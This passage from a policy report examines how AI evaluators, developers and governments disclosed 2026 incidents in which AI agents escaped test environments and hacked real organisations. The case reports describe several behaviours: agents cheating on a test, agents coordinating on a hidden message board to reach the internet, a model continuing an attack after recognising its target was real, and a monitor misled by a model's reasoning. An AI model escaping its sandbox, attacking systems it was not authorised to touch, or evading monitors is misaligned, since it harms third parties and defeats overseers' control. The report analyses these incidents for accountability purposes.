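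The redaction statement covers less than a reader might assume. The investigators left out some search terms because they named outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident. They may have had good reasons, such as unrepaired flaws in those services. But the conclusions were about how the agents behaved, and a service's name can matter a great deal to its customers even if it doesn't affect those conclusions. A second statement could say whether anyone had withheld information that an affected party needed, and whether that party had received it privately.

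The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. OpenAI called the investigation independent. This is fair with respect to the investigators' pay and conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and controlled the redactions.

### Evaluators inside the developer

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems and staff, instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Amodei's commitment.

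Short exercises of this kind had already taken place. In March 2026, a METR employee reported finding several new weaknesses after spending three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood reported in October that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also exposed new weaknesses. The OpenAI exercise partly filled a gap in the Hugging Face investigation, whose investigators had not been allowed to consider how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

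OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are the clearest progress since the pledges. Progress at Anthropic is harder to see. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no second exercise inside the company.

Publication terms matter more when an evaluator has deeper access. An evaluator that only queries a released model can publish nearly everything it learns, because anyone else could run the same queries. An evaluator that reads source code and training data relies on confidential information for most of its findings. Under the terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, the developer could have blocked any conclusion that relied on such information. On those terms, a developer could block most of an embedded evaluator's findings, even though that evaluator could learn far more than an outside tester.

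Contracts can avoid this by treating conclusions separately from evidence. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could remove facts but not veto METR's judgement. Apollo's terms with OpenAI go further in one respect by letting Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. That right could matter a lot if the terms define "confidential" as broadly as OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, which cover anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model. OpenAI could then remove nearly all the evidence, but Apollo could still tell readers how much the redactions weakened the case it could present.

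### Researchers with no contract

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer owes it no duty of confidence, but can only test what the developer has released. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, three of which had no company involvement. All three were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so the developers can't withdraw access from a critic.

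Most leading American models run on the developer's computers, so a researcher needs an account and has to accept the terms of service. These terms commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or requesting dangerous content, which a safety test may involve. The developer can close the account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued that fear of this discourages some researchers from testing models or publishing what they find. Some companies run special access programmes for researchers, but the company decides who gets in.

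"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers offer researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. The technical part protects their accounts from suspension. To provide it, a developer could have a university or another independent body vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

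A developer could object that criminals would pose as researchers, since a request for nerve-agent instructions looks the same whoever types it. Vetting researchers would address much of this concern, but it would exclude some capable people who don't belong to an institution. The promise would bind only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor could still charge someone who used an answer to hurt people, and a third party could still sue over damage to its own systems.

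Longpre and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for a standard form for reporting flaws and for broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, modelled on the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security holes. They also wanted shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it might affect, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

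Safe harbour would have helped Cedar, because an independent researcher who found the faulty filter in Alder's released model could have told Cedar the same day, while Alder's own evaluator would have had to ask for permission. But safe harbour does not give outsiders access to unreleased models or a developer's logs, so it would not help them discover an incident like the one at Hugging Face from the developer's side.

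### Who must warn

| Arrangement | Access | Control of publication | Payment from the developer | Duty to warn affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of the models | Developer, under NDA | None, but free use of models | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards | OpenAI must approve in writing | On offer, never tied to results | None in the excerpts |
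| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning | OpenAI must approve | None, but free use of models | None known |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Unredacted report and, in 2025, staff interviews | Anthropic redacts its own report, METR comments on the redactions | None | None known |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models and non-public information from four developers | Each company controls its own facts, none can veto the report | None, but free use of models | None known |
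| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff | OpenAI may redact non-public information | None, but about $400,000 in free use | None known |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Source code, training data and monitoring systems, as needed | In Apollo's case, OpenAI may redact only confidential evidence | On offer under OpenAI's 2025 policy | None known |
| Researcher with no contract | Released models | Researcher, who may lose the account | None | None, but free to warn anyone |
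| Proposed safe harbour | Released models | Researcher, under agreed rules for reporting flaws | None required, though bounties are possible | To report flaws, not to warn victims directly |

Some of these arrangements now give evaluators better publication rights, but no evaluator is known to have a contractual duty to warn people at risk. Permission to warn would be a smaller step, but evaluators would still have to decide whether each warning was worth losing a client. A duty would remove that decision. If every evaluator had the same duty, a developer could not avoid warnings by hiring a more discreet evaluator, and would have less reason to punish one for doing what the law required.

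The main drawback of a duty to warn is that developers might admit fewer evaluators or show them less. Evaluators that feared liability might also issue warnings about every doubtful result, and affected parties would soon stop reading them. Limiting the duty to serious dangers that the developer has failed to address by a deadline would reduce both problems. The evaluator could send its warning to a public authority when it does not know who is at risk or when the details would help an attacker.

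Developers are unlikely to volunteer for such a duty, but legislators could create one without rewriting the contracts. One of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published already lets the other party disclose what a law or court order requires. That party must first try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceedings.

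## Case reports from 2026: who knew of an incident, and when others were told

AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Companies have since given dates that show roughly who knew of each break-in and when. Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the break-ins. Once they knew, developers usually published within about a week, but Google waited seven weeks and confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper asked about them.

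### One evaluator, four developers

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In its tests, a model had to break into a fictional company on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake, and in a few runs the models broke into real organisations. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

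Nobody noticed for months. The discovery began with a different incident, the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a post by OpenAI (2026) give most of the dates that followed:

1. On 23 July, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.
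2. By 24 July, it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April.
3. On 27 July, it told Irregular and contacted the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.
4. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website.
5. On 30 July, Anthropic published its account.
6. On 4 August, OpenAI published its own, and Meta disclosed a breach by 7 August.
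7. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

Irregular therefore warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It says it told all the affected developers in late July. This outcome is much better than the one in the invented case of Alder and Birch, in which an evaluator under NDA could not tell one client about another's fault. But Irregular had an easier task, because the fault was in its own test environment, so it could warn each client without revealing how another client's model worked.

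Irregular told the public much less. When three developers had gone public, it declined to say whether there were further incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Later in August it published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which described a single underlying issue and gave neither a total nor the dates of the break-ins. Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented yet, so a reader who believed Irregular would have concluded that no fourth developer was involved. Further down, Irregular made the weaker, accurate claim that the timing had let "some of the relevant parties" complete their disclosures. A suspicious reader could have found Google on the customer list on Irregular's website, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*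 did, but could not have known that Gemini was affected.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to counting the break-ins as one issue. He told The Record that a shared cause does not make them a single incident, and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

At least one victim would have needed to know how many models had got in to decide whether it had found all the damage. Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real domain, and several clients' models attacked that domain. Each developer could tell the domain's owner only about its own model, and Irregular was probably the only party that could give the total. Irregular says it made sure that the affected parties heard about the incidents, but it has not said whether this owner was told the total.

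Anthropic made the most detailed disclosure of the four. It named two of the three models (the third was an unreleased research model), described the harm to each organisation and admitted that one model had carried on after recognising that its target was real. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Meta disclosed one breach of an outside service and blamed a misconfigured test. Irregular told the BBC that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed.

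Anthropic also had to correct its account. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, it noticed a set of test runs that its first search had missed. These included a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published this in September and said it had by then notified all affected parties, which would include the organisation it could not reach in July.

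### Google's decision not to publish

Google says it learned of the break-ins in July, after Irregular reviewed its tests. It then investigated and told the three companies and the federal authorities, but it has not said when it told them. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, which relays The Wall Street Journal's report, says Google made nothing public until the Journal sent questions.

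Google gave three main reasons for this: Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company, it had done no damage, and the companies had been informed. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, and Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Google also did not regard the incidents as misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend.

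Private notice may well have been enough for the three companies. They could change passwords and check their logs, and publishing their names would have embarrassed them and perhaps attracted other attackers. But the comparison with a bug bounty is weak, because companies that offer bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three had not. The more important faults were also outside the companies' systems, in the test environment and perhaps in the model.

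Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing too late and ruling out a more serious danger too quickly, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. The argument for earlier disclosure is that a fault shared by several developers concerns everyone who runs similar tests, as well as the companies whose systems a model enters.

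Google was not the only one to know of the fault. If it had been, this argument would be decisive. By 30 July, Anthropic had publicly described the fault, named Irregular and urged other developers to search their own records. Irregular had told the affected developers and says it had already fixed the problem. An earlier announcement from Google would therefore probably have closed few test environments that were still open.

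Google did withhold other information. Anyone judging Irregular's work, or deciding whether tests of this kind needed regulation, counted three affected developers when there were four. Google also looked more careful than its rivals. As with the silent managers in Dye's model, outsiders could mistake it for a company with no bad news for seven weeks.

Von Arx's second criticism is harder for Google to answer. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from different points in the incident, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the company concluded that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, which is somewhat better evidence of good behaviour. But Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved, only that it was not the latest, and outsiders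 cannot run the same test on Gemini without access to the model and the records. If Gemini stops as reliably as Google says, publishing the evidence would have helped both Google and other developers.

### Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, were trying to cheat on their test. On 16 July, three days after the last significant attack, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. OpenAI said so publicly the next day (Fortune, 2026).

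One day is fast, but OpenAI had known about related problems for longer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company told a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August that its agents had been exchanging notes on a hidden message board throughout May and June, and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff noticed this escape and cleaned up the affected system. Two days later the agents escaped again, and nobody noticed until after the attack on Hugging Face.

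The first escape was a near miss of the kind that NASA's reporting system collects from pilots. OpenAI staff may have thought they had solved the problem, and nobody knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face, so a warning could not have named it. But a warning could still have helped other developers. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and found three break-ins within a day, so an earlier warning might have helped it find them sooner.

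OpenAI's agents had also broken into RubyGems in May. RubyGems is a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI revealed the break-in only after the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It is unclear when OpenAI found out or when it told RubyGems.

A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June. OpenAI knew about the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten and possibly as many as 40 days later. Anthropic contacted the three victims in its own case three days after finding the break-ins. One of them was hard to reach, and a national government should have been easier to contact.

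### The intervals

The table also includes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In late July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's tests. In the table, "unknown" means no date is public, and "self" means the developer found the incident without being told.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Developer told | Affected party told | Government told | Published | From discovery to publication |
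|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | Self | 27 July for two, later for the third | Unknown | 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Self | By September | Unknown | September | Weeks at most |
| OpenAI at Irregular | May, by one account | By 29 July | 29 July | By 4 August | Unknown | 4 August | At least 6 days |
| Meta at Irregular | May, by one account | By late July | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 August | About 1 to 2 weeks |
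| Google at Irregular | May | By late July | Late July | By 18 September | By 18 September | 18 September | About 7 weeks |
| Hugging Face | Until 13 July | By 16 July | Self, 20 July | Found it first | Unknown | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 1 day after OpenAI identified its agents |
| RubyGems | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | June | By August | By August | 10 September | 10 September | By October | Unknown |
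| UK AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | By early August | AISI is part of government | 4 August | 7 days |

The May dates for the OpenAI and Meta incidents come from Constantin's account, which places all four developers' incidents in that month. Anthropic's own dates show that this cannot be right for every case.

The column for governments has the most gaps. Some developers may have told an authority without saying so publicly. In August, The Record noted that neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. In September, Google said it had, but didn't say when.

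### Why the delays happened

Most of the delay in the Anthropic cases came from **late detection**. Between 85 and 114 days passed from the earliest of the first three break-ins to their discovery, and another six days passed before publication. Google's incidents also went unnoticed for longer than Google kept them quiet after discovering them.

Anthropic found its three cases within a day of starting to look, which suggests that the break-ins had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked. They were also hard to spot. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so an ordinary alarm goes off constantly. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec, quoted in The Record, thought that a testing company should have solved this problem before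 selling its services.

Hugging Face published its announcement before OpenAI did. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic's findings reached the other developers through Irregular. This sequence is some of the best evidence for disclosure, because a report about one company's agents led to the discovery of break-ins by another's. Much also depended on Hugging Face noticing an intruder, which the victims of Anthropic's agents had not done.

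A company that is still investigating an incident has good reason to wait before explaining it, but little reason to wait before warning others. On 30 July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had believed its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew much of this. It now thought its models had behaved recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic said it should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to publish quickly had limited the first analysis.

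Readers therefore had an overly reassuring explanation for more than a month. Waiting until September would have avoided this mistake but left victims without a warning in the meantime. The facts victims needed, such as which systems Claude had entered, did not depend on why it had done so. Anthropic's approach of telling victims first, publishing what it knew and correcting it later seems better than waiting for a complete analysis.

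The AISI case also suggests that a first report need not take long. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and published a technical account a week later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had worked with the software platform GitHub to notify the users the models had contacted. AISI's case was easier than most because it found no resulting harm. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI, which was slower than Irregular.

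OpenAI's investigations might explain part of the delay over Medicare. By 31 July it was looking into additional cases in which its agents had escaped, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Tracing which agent had done what could have taken weeks. Even so, OpenAI could have sent the Australian government a provisional warning as soon as it had good reason to think the portal was affected.

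Google's seven weeks are harder to explain as time spent investigating, because its stated position was that the incidents did not need to be published.

Confidentiality explains Irregular's behaviour better than Google's. Irregular said it timed its post out of respect for its customers' "respective processes". Its contracts are not public, so it may have been legally bound or may simply have wanted to keep its clients. Either way, it knew about four developers and let the public go on believing there were three. Google could have corrected that belief at any time by speaking publicly or letting Irregular do so.

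Confidentiality also slowed the sharing of evidence between parties that wanted to cooperate. One lesson Irregular drew was that companies need to agree in advance on how to share material such as records of what a model did. Negotiating these terms during an incident takes time that the victims may not have.

There is no direct evidence of **commercial interest** in any of these cases, so it can only be judged by how well it fits what the companies did. It is consistent with Google's silence, which ended when a newspaper was about to report the story. But Anthropic and Meta also had customers to lose, and they published within about two weeks. Fear of embarrassment would have given Anthropic more reason than Google to stay silent, because its models had taken login details and reached a company's live data, and the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. Anthropic may have expected the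 story to leak once it had told Irregular and the victims, or thought that candour would help its reputation.

The pattern makes more sense if Google had a rule that incidents that do no damage need no announcement. This is a poor rule for AI incidents because it excludes near misses, like the one United Airlines kept within the company before the TWA crash. It does spare the public trivial reports, and many companies in other industries would find it sensible. But a company can also apply it in its own favour, since the company decides what counts as damage and outsiders cannot check. A private report to an industry-wide body would have shared the lesson of Google's incidents without a public announcement.

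### Incidents that have not become public

Every case in the table eventually became public, so the table cannot show how often companies keep an incident secret permanently. Suppose developers discover 20 incidents. They publish eight after a week, confirm two after seven weeks because a journalist asks, and never mention the other ten. An outsider who studies the ten public cases will find an average delay of about two weeks ((8 × 1 + 2 × 7) / 10 = 2.2), although half the incidents remain hidden.

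The number of incidents a company reports is also a poor guide to its safety. As Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* points out, the count partly depends on whether anyone has searched the records. Anthropic reported four break-ins after an unusually wide search, and a developer that never searched would report none.

That search is the closest thing to evidence about undiscovered cases, though it covers only one company. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to hacking tests. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic searched its own records with its own model. In separate tests, one of its monitoring systems missed the Mythos 5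 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

METR's agreement with Anthropic allows a more independent check than the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI limited the dates covered. It includes records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

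These cases also cannot show how companies treat dangers that have no victim yet. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, so the developer knows that the victim may find them and go public, as Hugging Face did. If a test shows that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the evidence stays with the developer, the evaluator and any government agency that took part. Outsiders have no logs to check, and a journalist would need a source inside that group even to know what to ask.

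## Government records: classified testing and unpublished findings

An agency that tests an AI model before release may be the only party besides the developer that knows what the model can do. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the main government body for this testing, and it published some of its results. In June 2026, President Trump put security agencies in charge of a classified testing process, and the White House has kept even the general rules secret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs similar tests and still publishes findings, although it withholds some.

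### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three agencies 60 days to set up the testing: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

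The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require anyone to warn the people whom a model endangers. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

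The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has questioned whether CISA can do its share of the work. The agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. More of the work may therefore fall to the NSA, which has a much weaker tradition of publishing than a civilian agency like CAISI.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. The 30-day limit covers only the period before the partners get access, so the government could have the model for much longer than a month before the public does. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

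| Part of the process | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarking | It measures hacking ability, and three agencies set it up | The tests, the threshold and the results |
| Covered frontier model | The NSA director decides what counts | The definition, and any official list of covered models |
| Early government access | It is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The detailed terms and the companies taking part |
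| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together | Their names and the selection criteria |

Early access comes with nondisclosure requirements that protect the developer, so publishing a classified finding may require the developer's consent as well as declassification.

A hospital might still benefit even if it never hears about any findings. Trump also told officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital with such a model could look for security flaws in its own network, which might protect it better than a vague warning.

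Under the order, the testing provisions cannot be read as a mandatory licensing scheme, but developers may not feel free to refuse testing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to send Anthropic a directive. Within 90 minutes, the public had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, according to *Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit over the framework. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that saw this happen would have good reason to cooperate with the voluntary process.

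### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before Trump signed the order, the White House had already begun to restrict what CAISI told the public. In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Removing the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements, but it meant that fewer people would know to ask about results, as with an NDA that hides its own existence.

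In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally but no longer reported the dangers it found.

The Journal's sources described a struggle within the administration over who should control the testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight, while some officials thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger CAISI. As far as the reporting shows, the pressure to stop publishing came from the government, not from the companies whose models CAISI tested. In the evaluators' cases, by contrast, the developer was usually the party with something to protect.

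The halt was not complete, as CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). The assessment compared Kimi K3 with leading American models but did not name them, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

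Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. As of 8 November, the unit, by then called CAISSI, had not resumed them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It also had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April and his successor a few months, so the head of its parent institute was standing in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings or let officials soften them to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

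On 24 November, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for evaluating the "uplift" from AI, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The guidance covers how to test, so hospitals and regulators cannot learn from it what tests have found.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that it was complete but declined to describe it. The framework is unclassified, but the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, and three sources said there was no plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). According to Stan's *A secret AI review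 framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, although Nvidia, which supports open models, sent staff.

The framework probably contains few facts about particular dangers, but its confidentiality terms could settle whether affected parties can ever expect a warning. For example, a hospital has some hope of hearing about a serious fault if the terms let officials name a developer once a model is on sale. If the terms permanently forbid this, the hospital needs another source.

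Protect Democracy argues that people working on the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in cannot tell whether the government tests for those failures, or whether their own fixes conflict with federal requirements. They may duplicate the government's work, or leave a gap because they assume the government has covered it.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for early access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. Even a complete victory would therefore not reveal the test results.

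Protect Democracy (2026) proposed a court order requiring the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

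The government withheld in full all 30 records (60 pages) covered by its letter and index. The table follows the summary in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law) and 5 (privileged internal communications) |
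| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

Officials began approving trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework, so they were evidently making decisions about access before they had final rules for it. They sent a message about once every three days. The index lists no record described as participation terms for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump created in the same order.

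The government's case for an exemption is strongest for the names of trusted partners, which it says come from developers' confidential customer lists. Companies commonly treat such lists as trade secrets, and knowing who has early access would be useful to anyone who wanted to steal a powerful hacking model. The case is weaker for the criteria for choosing partners, because they could be general enough not to identify any customer.

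The claim that the framework itself is a national-security secret is harder to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. The Obama-era classification order allows officials to classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official directs this for each document individually. White House staff had also gone through the framework with companies, and probably not everyone at those meetings had a security clearance.

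Exemption 5 also looks like a weak basis for withholding a finished policy. It protects advice and drafts so that officials can speak frankly, and courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide the rules they apply. The Exemption 3 claim relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. That law shields information about cyber threats that companies give the government, and a framework that officials wrote themselves does not obviously qualify.

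By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any parts that are not exempt, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security.

### When the government is the client

Besides testing models, governments pay developers for advice about AI risks. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. The planned work included using Anthropic's experience in forecasting risks to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI.

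The source of a forecast's funding can determine who may read it. If Anthropic predicts in its own safety report that criminals will soon use AI agents against hospitals, it can publish the prediction. If it writes the same prediction for the military, an official may be able to classify it, because classification rules cover information produced for the government. Anthropic would keep the right to discuss what it already knew. But hospitals would not see a forecast that draws on secret intelligence about adversaries, even though it might be better than anything Anthropic could write alone.

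The argument for such contracts is that the military can act on a forecast, for example by disrupting a criminal group before it attacks, whereas a public report would also alert the group. Hospitals are better off under this arrangement only if someone acts on the forecast, and they have no way to check whether anyone has.

The US government is also an unusually powerful client. A developer that annoys it could lose its contracts, as an evaluator does when it annoys a developer, but could also lose its ability to sell a model, as Anthropic found in June. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Allen wrote for the organisation suing the government, and no public case shows a developer withholding a safety warning for fear of retaliation,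 though such fear would leave little evidence.

### What cleared staff can tell their colleagues

In early 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks, it promised that safety researchers with security clearances would be involved. If a model misbehaves on a classified network, the record of what it did may be classified too, so a developer without cleared staff might never learn about the fault.

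Clearance lets these researchers receive the information but not pass it on. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, has one cleared safety researcher, and an agency tells her about a dangerous fault in Alder's model. The table shows what the general US classification rules allow her to tell an engineer without a clearance.

| What the researcher knows | May she tell the engineer? |
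|---|---|
| A fault that Alder found in its own private tests | Yes, as long as she does not say that the agency found it too |
| A fault that she knows about only from the agency's classified tests | No |
| A result she produced under a government contract that may need classification | Not while the agency is deciding |
| A classified result that has leaked to a newspaper | She may not confirm it or add to it |
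| Her advice to delay a release | Yes, if the advice does not give away the classified reason |
| Something whose status she is unsure about | Only after an authorised official confirms that it is unclassified |

The last two rows cause most of the practical problems. Telling the engineer to test the model against a certain brand of hospital equipment could reveal the finding almost as clearly as stating it, but a safe instruction like "test more thoroughly" is nearly useless. She could ask the agency to approve an unclassified sentence about where to look, which may be all the engineer needs if the agency is quick and sensible.

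Alder could instead ask the government to give the engineer a security clearance. That can take months, and the engineer would also need a reason to see this particular information. The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens, so many foreign researchers at American AI companies would not qualify.

A cleared executive could also stop the release without explaining why. This could prevent a disaster, but the engineers would not know what to repair, and colleagues could not tell a well-founded order from a mistake. If Alder did repair the model, its customers would be safer but would not know they had been at risk. Birch and Cedar, whose models might have the same fault, would get no help unless the agency told cleared staff at those companies.

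### Whether outcomes can be public while methods stay secret

The White House has argued that parts of the testing need to remain secret and that national-security tests can contain classified information (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*). There are clear reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If the NSA asks models to break into a certain type of power-station controller and publishes the task, attackers learn which controller it is worried about. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and the test would then no longer measure much.

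Test results can also be sensitive, because American agencies may use the same models for their own operations. An adversary that learned a model had scored highly against one kind of target could strengthen its defences there. It might even infer from the threshold for a covered model which attacks the NSA considers new and which it can already carry out or stop.

These are good reasons to withhold tasks, scores for particular targets and perhaps the threshold, but weaker reasons to withhold a general conclusion. The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much officials can publish without teaching anyone to hack. The testers used 41 known flaws in software from the Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards exploiting them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.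 The American models reached the most serious level, full control of the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it in none.

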